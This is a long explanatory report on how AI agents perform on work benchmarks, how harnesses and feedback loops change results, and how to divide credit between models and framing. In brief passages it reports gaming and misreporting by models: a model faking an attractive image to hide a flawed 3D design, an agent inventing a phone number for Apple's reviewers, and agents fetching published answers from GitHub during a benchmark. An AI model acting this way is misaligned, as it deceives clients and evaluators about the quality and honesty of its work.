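| GDPval | Assignments from 44 occupations | Experts who don't know which work is AI's | Best model close to human level (September 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, on the new v2 tasks (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 completed freelance projects | People judging as a client would | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
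| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Regular work at one research group | Marking scheme based on standards for staff | 65% of marks (October 2026) | None of six models met the employee standard (November 2026) |

Results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ largely because somebody has already done more of the preparation for GDPval's tasks. Models did best on GDPval when they were given the brief, the data and the formatting rules. Transformer noted that they seemed weaker in occupations where people have to build relationships or work out what a client wants. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index tend to be longer, so early mistakes are more likely to spoil the final product.

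The work products differ too. GDPval contains many documents, slides and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index includes 3D models, video and audio, which are harder for models to inspect. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that on one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed.

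Partial marks can also make a model look more useful than it is. A floor plan that meets nine of ten requirements might score 90%, but it still fails if the client rejects it over the missing one. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the marks on Epoch AI's tasks and still fall short of the standard for staff.

The choice of grader can make an even bigger difference. The Remote Labor Index tested AI judges, which gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human graders gave it, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. The judges ranked the models correctly but had the same trouble with professional software as the models they were grading. Kapoor and colleagues say that GDPval results often come from a version with an AI grader. Scores may well be less inflated there, since an AI grader can read a report more easily than it can inspect a 3D model.

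The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical work and any project that requires direct contact with the client. It therefore keeps Yao's assumption that the agent works alone, and a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelancers' jobs.

### Letting an agent loose on a real task

An open-world evaluation tests an AI system on a long, real task that no program can grade. Researchers run one or a few of these tasks, help the system past incidental obstacles and study the record of what it did. CRUX, a collaboration of 17 researchers from universities, government, industry and civil society, runs these evaluations regularly.

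For its first test, the team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple to test the work around the code, such as filling in Apple's forms, publishing a privacy policy and responding to reviewers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a widely used harness. The team spent about eight hours setting up the agent's computer and accounts, and did two practice runs.

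The agent built an app for breathing exercises and submitted it in 45 minutes. It couldn't find the login details the team had given it, so a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, but Apple still approved the app ten days after submission. The app worked well apart from a sound switch that did nothing.

A program that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a complete success and missed the invented number. The evaluation cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that went on building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. A faster model would barely have changed the launch date, because waiting for Apple took up nearly all of the ten days.

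One successful run can't show how often the agent would succeed, or whether another model would do better. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that it is hard to separate an agent's work from the help it receives. They use the method to learn what agents can do under good conditions before it becomes common. In this case, they warned Apple four weeks before publishing because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

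### Is the gap narrowing?

The Remote Labor Index has the clearest series of scores. Its best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 4.17% with Opus 4.6, 16.1% with Fable 5 in July 2026 and 41.3% in November. That is a 16-fold increase in just over a year, or a doubling about every three months. This pace can't continue for long, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

Models are improving quickly at freelance projects, which has narrowed the gap between paid work and one test but not another. At the end of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, was about 78 points above the first Remote Labor Index result. Even a perfect score would now be only 59 points above Fable 5.2's result on the index. But the gap between FrontierMath and the index has grown from 38 points to about 53, because the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard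 mathematics, has risen by even more points, to 94%.

Better models account for only part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the testers added a second agent for the July results that inspected the work and sent it back for correction, and they set a spending limit of $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Fable 5 also attempted only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to it, though counting the other 22 as failures would lower its score only to 14.6%.

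Developers may also have begun to train models for this kind of work. The organisers keep 230 of the projects private, so models can't easily memorise the answers, but developers can still train them on similar freelance jobs. That training would make the models more useful for such jobs, but it would also make the score a poorer guide to how well they do other work.

Epoch AI's tests suggest slower progress toward work that an employer would accept. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own job, including writing an article and moving another from Google Docs to the group's website. They failed all three. Newer agents earn most of the marks on a wider set of tasks, but a manager at Epoch AI still could not rely on them to do the work as well as an employee.

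The higher scores on the Remote Labor Index are evidence of greater capability, but they do not by themselves show a shorter transfer lag. Fable 5.2's work would still be unacceptable on almost 59 of every 100 projects, so a client has to inspect every delivery. Checking a logo may take a minute, but checking a building design may require an architect to open the 3D model and verify the measurements, which could use up much of the saving.

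## How much does better framing add when the model stays the same?

A better harness sometimes raises a model's success rate by 20 percentage points or more, but sometimes researchers can't distinguish its effect from chance. The largest gains mostly come from replacing a harness that was limiting the model. Success rates usually differ by a few points between well-built harnesses, though one can cost many times as much to run as another.

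### What a harness does

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send it everything it needs each time. Suppose an insurer's agent is working on a burst-pipe claim. The harness first selects the context, which is what the model will see: the instructions, the policy, the plumber's report and a record of the steps so far. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and this limit is its context window. If a long policy fills most of the window, there may be no room for the report.

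The harness also gives the model tools, such as a search of the insurer's records. The model can't run the search itself, so it writes a request. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model chooses its next step. ReAct, one of two harnesses that METR uses for most of its measurements, does little more than repeat this loop.

Some harnesses divide the task among several copies of the model. In METR's other harness, Triframe, one copy suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions and several more compare them. The harness carries out only the highest-rated action. An insurer might instead have one copy decide whether the policy covers the leak while another estimates the cost of the repair.

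The harness can then check the output, for example by running tests on a program. It can also run the model several times and use another model to judge the attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a trial of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. With one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.7% in a harness called Terminus-Kira. With five attempts and a second model as judge, the score was 79.4%. The extra 4.7 points required about five times as much work from the main model, plus the judging.

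When a check fails, the harness can send the error back and let the model try again. It also determines when to stop, and harnesses differ a lot in this. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three harnesses and found that Goose usually gave up when it was stuck, while OpenHands more often finished with a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These patterns appeared with both models tested. An insurer, for example, would much rather have an agent that gives up and passes the claim to a person than one that pays the wrong amount.

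These choices affect one another. For example, more tools produce more results to fit into the context, and more retries fill it faster. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, lists 12 dimensions on which their harnesses differ and warns against judging any one dimension on its own.

### Choosing the problem and defining success

A good harness can't make up for a badly chosen problem. If the insurer already pays burst-pipe claims within a day but takes six weeks to pay subsidence claims, an excellent agent for burst-pipe claims will barely shorten the average wait. Framing includes choosing the problem and defining what counts as a good result.

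Changing the definition of success can change a score substantially while the model and harness stay the same. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In more than half of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the test disagreed. One test required agents to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instructions never mentioned. After the repairs, some agents' scores moved by up to 12 points. On five tasks, success rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, largely because the repaired tests accepted valid solutions that the old ones had rejected, not because the agents could do more.

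The definition of success also affects which harness looks best. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data and collecting job applicants' documents. Agents earned at least 80% of the marks in about half of their attempts but met every requirement in only about a quarter. In a task on expense policy, 64 of the 70 combinations of model and harness got the main rulings right, but 21 failed to cite an exception that applied. Choosing a separate harness for each model, instead of one for all, raised the share of fully complete work by about 2.6 percentage points and left the average mark almost unchanged. So an insurer that needs complete files might choose a different harness from one that only needs a good first draft.

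The results below are about harnesses, which are only part of framing. Experiments with a fixed model don't measure the value of choosing a better problem, because the researchers give every harness the same tasks. Measuring that value would take field trials inside organisations.

### Experiments that found large gains

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Both used the same model, Qwen3.6, and allowed 480 seconds per attempt. In the basic version, the record of the work grew until it filled the context window, and then the run ended. In the improved version, once the window was half full, the harness cut the middle out of all but the four newest tool results. It also told the model to try something else when the model kept repeating a failing command.

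| Context window (tokens) | Solved with basic version | Solved with improved version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The improved version solved two-thirds more tasks with the smallest window. It also took about twice as many steps, because many of the basic runs had ended early. The advantage disappeared with the largest window, where almost no run reached the limit. Lewis found the same pattern on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs. The improved version solved 72 tasks there with a small window, compared with 31 for the basic version, and 99 with a large window, compared with 101. The experiment is good evidence that a harness matters when the work doesn't fit into the window. But many current models have windows of 200,000 tokens or more, so fewer tasks will reach the limit.

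A much larger comparison also favours careful harness design. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, run at a cost of about $40,000. For two benchmarks, it compares a harness built for that kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the computations in scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks. On the software tasks, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the specialised harness and 34% with the general one, according to leaderboard figures cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

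In the logs, agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may well have helped, but easy tasks can be easier to check, so we can't infer from this correlation how much success rates would rise if a harness made every agent check its results.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data from the same leaderboard, by then covering 18 models, to ask whether models or harnesses explain more of the differences in results. The benchmark and the cost of the run together explained about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding which harness was used improved the predictions more than adding which model was used. In the strongest cases, a specialised harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Since the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about tenfold a year, they equate this with roughly two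 years of progress in models.

The analysis holds cost constant, so the result is about value for money. It also depends heavily on the general-purpose harness used as a baseline. The researchers say many of the same harnesses would look even better against a baseline without tools. Most of the specialised harnesses ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good harness from one run on an easy benchmark. The researchers tried to correct for this by accounting for the benchmark first.

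*How good is your harness?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used a statistical method to separate the effects of models and harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. It found that choosing the best harness improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues go further, claiming that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are close in ability. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared harness, but moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that harness to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points, to 55.4%.

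### Experiments that found little or no gain

In February 2026, METR tested whether its simple harnesses were making models look weaker than they are. It compared its ReAct harness with Anthropic's Claude Code, both running Opus 4.5, and its Triframe harness with OpenAI's Codex, both running GPT-5. For each pair, it estimated the length of the tasks each agent could complete, then repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

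METR considered whether its comparison was unfair to the commercial products. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. But both products are mostly for people who check the work as it proceeds, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. So the comparison shows no benefit for unattended work with those two models, but it doesn't test whether the products help a programmer who is present.

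Vats and Golev gave 50 command-line tasks to two models in each of three harnesses, for 300 runs in all. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks, depending on the harness, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. Token use varied far more between harnesses. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so the difference probably came from how much text it sent per turn, and perhaps partly from how the harnesses count tokens. The experiment was very likely to detect a token difference that large, but with only 50 tasks it could easily have missed a real difference of several points in success rate.

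In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most earlier experiments lacked. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

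They also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, enough to measure small differences. Eight of the 12 differences between pairs of harnesses were within 5 points, even allowing for chance. There were some real differences, but they didn't consistently favor one harness. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a long response was cut off, but it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This is the best evidence that a company already using a decent harness shouldn't expect much more success from switching to another, at least for software repair.

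Two broader comparisons found something similar. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models in two harnesses each, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models follow a bank's rules of conduct, which is closer to the insurer's work. Averaged over the models, the share of correct decisions ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across five harnesses. However, one model was right in 82.1% of cases when it had to search for the policy and 93.6% when the harness added a reviewer.

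### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Comparing a new harness with the minimally connected version would show an enormous gain. The general-purpose harness in Kapoor and colleagues' tests may likewise have been a poor choice for repairing software, whereas METR's baselines were simple but worked well.

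Time limits can have the same effect. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a harness built for Terminal-Bench. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex was mainly faster, which is worth money to a company but doesn't mean it made the model much more capable.

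Other gains come from tuning a harness to the test. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a program that searches for better harnesses automatically. The best harness it found for Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, against 74.7% for a hand-built one. Several teams were already optimising directly for that benchmark, and part of such a gain may disappear on other work. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard one harness because its instructions contained examples from the test. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen agents with web access fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers cut off the agents' internet access.

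Leaderboards add a further bias because people compare the winners. Suppose ten harnesses are equally good, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the same as the spread in earlier reruns on SWE-bench Verified. The highest score will on average be 2.3 points above the true value and 4.6 points above the lowest. It would be wrong to credit any of that gap to the winner's design, since it is all due to chance. Choosing the best model from a leaderboard creates the same bias, which therefore inflates both sides of the comparison in *How good is your harness?* unless the method corrects for it.

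How important the harness looks also depends on which models a study compares. Shi and colleagues included small, cheap models alongside the leading ones, which makes the model look important, while Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to leading models of similar ability, which makes the harness look important. Both can be right, because an insurer choosing between three top models may gain more from its harness, but a good harness won't turn a very weak model into a strong one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, similarly judges that gaps between harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are often well above the margin of error, but that agents still need strong planning and coding skills from the model.

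Finally, some tasks depend more on the harness than others, as Lewis found by varying the context window. Clever context management might help with a dispute involving ten years of letters, but probably not with a short claim that has three documents.

The experiments suggest that adding a competent harness helps far more than improving one that is already competent. This supports the forecast much more for organisations that still paste documents into a chatbot than for those that already use a good agent. Lower costs could still help the second group, since an insurer that spends a fortieth as much on each claim can run the system on many more claims or have it check each decision several times.

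### Will the gains survive the next model?

A harness can lose its value when a new model no longer has the weakness it was built around, as in Lewis's wide-window result, where the extra settings became unnecessary once the model had enough room. Liu and Han found something similar when they ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on their 45 hard tasks. They tested a year-old release, then the current release without its file-editing tools, and then without its command line. Each version scored within one task of the unmodified current release. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness on a fixed model and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

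Other gains do carry over to other models. Lewis moved the improved configuration to three more models without retuning it and kept the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54 and Nemotron from 16 to 25. The models came from the same period, not successive generations, but the result shows that a harness that fixes a common problem can help models it wasn't designed for.

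Researchers disagree about whether stronger models depend less on their harnesses. In Yao and colleagues' tests, models with higher average scores varied less from one harness to another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models on research questions in three harnesses. Jason Starace had predicted the same pattern before running that experiment, but the results contradicted the prediction. On the harder questions, the score of the strongest Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, varied by 28 points across harnesses, more than the scores of the smaller Anthropic models. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different set of tools, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

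Gundlach and colleagues had too little data over time to measure a trend, but they think harnesses will stay important or become more so. They also speculate that a company like Anthropic could gain an advantage over rivals by training its models inside its own harness and improving the two together. A new model might then work worse in an outside developer's existing harness. Liu and Han cite some evidence of such dependence, from work in which models trained on one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. But a maker's own harness isn't reliably better. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), in which models have to improve harnesses, compared each maker's own harness with a shared one across 20 pairings of model and task, and the shared one did better in 11.

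Framing is most likely to stay useful when it supplies information a model can't learn in training. Future models will still need to be given the news that an insurer changed its exclusions last Tuesday, or the rules for which payments need a manager's approval. But instructions to read the whole report before answering may be useless in a year.

### Dividing the credit

Companies usually change the model and the framing together, then want to know which mattered more. Suppose the insurer tests all four combinations of old and new model with old and new framing on the same claims.

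| | Old framing | New framing |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 60% | 80% |

If the insurer introduces the new model first, success rises from 40% to 60%, and the new framing then raises it to 80%, so each gets credit for 20 points. If it introduces the framing first, success rises from 40% to 55%, and the model then adds 25 points. Success reaches 80% either way, but the model appears much more important when it is introduced second.

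A fair-looking solution is to average over the two orders:

- model: (20 + 25) ÷ 2 = 22.5 points
- framing: (20 + 15) ÷ 2 = 17.5 points

The answers differ because the two changes work better together. On its own, the model adds 20 points and the framing adds 15, which would take success from 40% to 75%. The actual result is 80%. The extra 5 points are the interaction:

interaction = 80 − 60 − 55 + 40 = 5

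Neither change produces those 5 points alone. If we credit the changes in order, the second gets all 5, while averaging over the two orders gives each 2.5. If the interaction is larger than the difference between the two separate gains, the order also determines which change gets more credit. Suppose the final success rate were 85%, with the other three figures unchanged. The model would get 20 points and the framing 25 if we credited the model first, but the model would get 30 and the framing 15 if we credited the framing first.

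Researchers' methods differ in the same way. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests agents on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores between the model, the harness, their interaction and chance differences between runs. Because it squares differences from the average, this method exaggerates the larger effect. In the original example, it would attribute 62% of the variation to the model and 37% to the framing, whereas averaging over the two orders gives 56% and 44%. *MedicalHarness* also defines a "harness share" that includes the whole interaction. Including it would add less than one percentage point in this example, but could add much more where harnesses suit some models and not others.

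Whether better framing or a better model adds more can also depend on the scale used to measure the gains. Gundlach and colleagues convert success rates into the logarithm of the odds, because a point gained near 0% or 100% often takes more progress than one in the middle. Moving from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 2.25, and moving from 60% to 80% multiplies them by 2.67. If a better model produced the first gain and better framing the second, the two gains would be equal in percentage points, but the gain from framing would be larger on the odds scale.

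To decide what to buy next, the insurer can look at how much each purchase would add to what it already has. The new framing will add 20 points if it already has the new model, and the new model will add 25 if it already has the new framing. It can compare either gain with the price of getting it, without having to divide the interaction effect between the model and the framing.

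## How do feedback loops make a system better after it is deployed?

Feedback loops have brought the largest gains where a program can check each attempt within minutes. Agents that write down their own lessons tend to do better when they repeat a task, but often do no better on new tasks. Developers can also retrain a model on users' responses, but this requires a very large number of users.

Feedback loops differ in what they change. Within one task, a system can revise its answer. Between tasks, the harness can change, including any notes it stores for the model. The developer can also train the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

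### Revising an answer within one task

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs by variation and selection. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user describes the problem, supplies a simple first program and writes a verifier, which AlphaEvolve can't alter. The verifier runs and scores each program. A language model then writes variations on some of the best programs so far, the verifier scores those, and the cycle repeats.

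Often the evolving program is itself a search method. For example, it might get 100 seconds to find the best way it can to pack shapes into a box. One slow, compute-intensive call to the model can therefore lead to millions of attempts that each take little compute.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. On one of the simpler problems, a cheap model beat the published result for a few dollars. It needed about twice as many calls as a model costing at least 15 times as much per token, so the feedback loop made up for a weaker model. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

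Better models have also made the loop more productive. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions of samples from a model and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and benefits from the best models available. The two systems also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that loops and models contribute to progress together.

Some of the resulting programs are in daily use. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had run in Google's data centres for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google Cloud says AlphaEvolve also made one component of the Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut their training time by only 1%. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company and outside customer, used AlphaEvolve to make some of its simulation models roughly four times faster, according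 to Google DeepMind (2026). All these figures come from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve.

Refinement systems use the same kind of loop on the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A refinement system proposes a rule, tests it on the example pairs and uses the mismatches to revise it. Poetiq, a startup, built one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, found that it raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31. The extra cost is roughly $130 for each additional puzzle solved. An insurer might pay that to settle a disputed £50,000 claim, but not a claim for a burst pipe. Poetiq's system still scored higher and cost less than Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 45% at $77.16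 per puzzle, as TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reported.

Completing a task doesn't necessarily make AlphaEvolve or Poetiq's system better at the next one. The improvement lasts only if somebody keeps the answer and uses it, as Google did with the scheduling rule.

### Revising the notes between tasks

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called ACE that keeps a playbook of short entries, such as a strategy or a common mistake. After each task, the model reviews the record of what happened and proposes new entries, which an ordinary program merges into the playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it helped or did harm. An insurer's playbook, for example, might gain a warning that one of its policies excludes slow leaks.

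ACE's developers tested it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. It raised the average score of an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.5% without changing the model's weights. The agent learned from signals such as whether its code ran, without being given the correct answers.

The same method failed when the feedback was poor. On a test of labelling terms in financial documents, the model scored 70.7% without a playbook. When ACE received the correct answer after each attempt, the score rose to 76.7%, but without the answers it fell to 67.3%. Only the quality of the feedback differed, so this is unusually clear evidence that a feedback loop without a reliable verifier can make a system worse.

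ACE adds small entries to the model's notes because rewriting them all at once is risky. With an earlier method that did this, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy had reached 66.7%. In the next rewrite, the model shrank the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes.

### Retraining the model on users' responses

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns those responses into training. In a simplified version, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

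0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion therefore earns the model points on average only if it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Training makes choices that earned points more likely and choices that lost points less likely.

This calculation needs responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, which provided the data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with about a fifth fewer interruptions.

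Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that writes and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours, after checking that it hadn't become worse on their tests. When versions were compared among real users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and the delay fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, given that each cycle uses billions of tokens of user interactions.

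### What a loop needs

Each of these loops has a verifier that is quick and inexpensive enough to use repeatedly, and each needs someone with the authority to act on the result. Cursor owns the editor and the model, and can release a new version the same day. In an insurance company, a claims handler might spot an error in five minutes and then wait six weeks for the compliance department to approve a new instruction, a delay that a faster model would not shorten.

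Many researchers expect AI to improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to check. Quick checks allow more attempts per day, clear results show which attempts to keep, and developers can use the same checks as rewards in training. ARC Prize went further in December 2025, judging that AI could already automate tasks reliably if the model had enough knowledge of the field and the task gave feedback that a system could verify.

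One limit on these feedback loops is the cost of verifiers. ARC Prize said that collecting expert knowledge and building verifiers is expensive, specialised work, and that many, if not most, of the problems AI could automate cost more to set up than society would currently pay. In some fields, more money may not solve the problem. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that complex biology, clinical medicine and the social sciences often lack cheap, clear checks with little random error.

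People may also be unable to specify the check in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* notes that many details of an experiment emerge only once the first results come in. A user of AlphaEvolve may see a high-scoring program, realise that the score left something out and rewrite the verifier. The fast loop, which generates and scores programs, then needs a slower one in which a person reviews the results and revises the verifier.

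How easily an output can be checked is also a poor guide to how much it matters. An insurer can check within a second whether a letter contains the right policy number, but may not learn for a year whether the decision in the letter survives an appeal. If the insurer improves only what it can check quickly, it will make the policy numbers more accurate without necessarily making better decisions.

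### How long does it take to halve the failures?

A simple model shows how much the length of a cycle matters. Suppose the insurer's system gets 20% of claims wrong, and each cycle removes a tenth of the failures that remain:

failure rate after *n* cycles = 20% × 0.9ⁿ

The rate falls below 10% in the seventh cycle. That takes seven weeks if the insurer completes a cycle every week and seven years if it relies on a yearly audit.

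Fixes can also break things. Suppose each cycle adds half a percentage point of new failures. The formula becomes:

failure rate after *n* cycles = 5% + 15% × 0.9ⁿ

| Cycles | No new failures | Half a point of new failures per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 9.6% | 12.2% |
| 11 | 6.3% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| 52 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Halving the failures now takes eleven cycles, and the rate never falls below 5% because at that level each cycle adds as many failures as it removes, half a percentage point. This minimum equals the new failures added per cycle divided by the share of existing failures removed, so testing each change before release can matter more in the long run than making changes faster.

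Faster cycles do lower the floor when the new failures come from outside, for example because the insurer keeps changing its policies. If such changes add half a percentage point a month to the failure rate and each cycle removes a tenth of the failures, the floor is 5% with monthly cycles and just over 1% with weekly ones.

Real loops probably slow down more than the model implies, because the failures that remain after the common ones are fixed are harder to find. If a senior handler checks fifty decisions every Friday, a fault that affects one decision in a thousand will turn up about once every twenty weeks. Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a change has worked. Cutting failures from 20% to 18% reduces the expected count in fifty decisions from ten to nine, but chance alone typically moves the count by about three. To tell the two rates apart reliably, the insurer would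 need to check roughly 6,000 decisions before the change and another 6,000 after it. Cursor can collect that many responses almost at once. The insurer would need far fewer if it ran the old and new versions on the same stored claims.

### Do stored lessons help with new tasks?

The most favourable recent result comes from a company that sells memory for agents. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent 97 simulated banking requests and let it attempt each one four times, using the same model, Mistral Large, throughout. The comparison agent could already search about 700 policy documents. When the first agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the comparison agent. The rate reached 2.6 times that of the comparison agent when the first agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

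However, the agents with memory did about as well as those without on the first attempt, when every request was new. Their gain came from seeing the same requests again. That is valuable to a bank with many recurring requests, but it doesn't show that the agents became better at banking in general.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separated the two effects. Its agents solved a stream of grid puzzles in which the same rules recurred with different grids. Each wrong answer or extra example used up part of a budget. The researchers measured how much less of the budget these agents used than agents that had kept nothing from earlier puzzles.

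| What the agent kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 12%, within the range of chance | 0% |
| Notes written with expert guidance (GLM-5.3 Flash) | 74% | 7%, within the range of chance |
| Retrained weights (Qwen3.5-9B) | 57% | 29% |

The expert guidance told the model to write, check and save a program for each rule. A program for one rule doesn't help with another, which explains the small saving on new rules. Only retraining clearly helped with new rules, but it trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate the stronger GLM model, which had expert guidance. Attempts to train Qwen in this role without a teacher failed, including one that rewarded its own successes. So the experiment doesn't show that a model can improve just as much from its own experience.

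Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) found that stored lessons carry over only in part to new tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* tested methods that write and revise instructions for tasks such as editing spreadsheets. Of the 21 sets of instructions that improved results on the practice tasks, five kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. One method changed an instruction from creating a summary file when the task required one to creating one every time. After this change, the practice score rose by five points and the score on new tasks fell by five.

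In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) retested two memory methods on web-browsing tasks and found no reliable improvement. The better method added 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, which could easily be chance, and lost 4.5 points when they were shuffled. The usual order started with easy tasks, which probably gave the agent better early lessons. The stored advice also included plausible mistakes, such as telling a browser-only agent to call an API.

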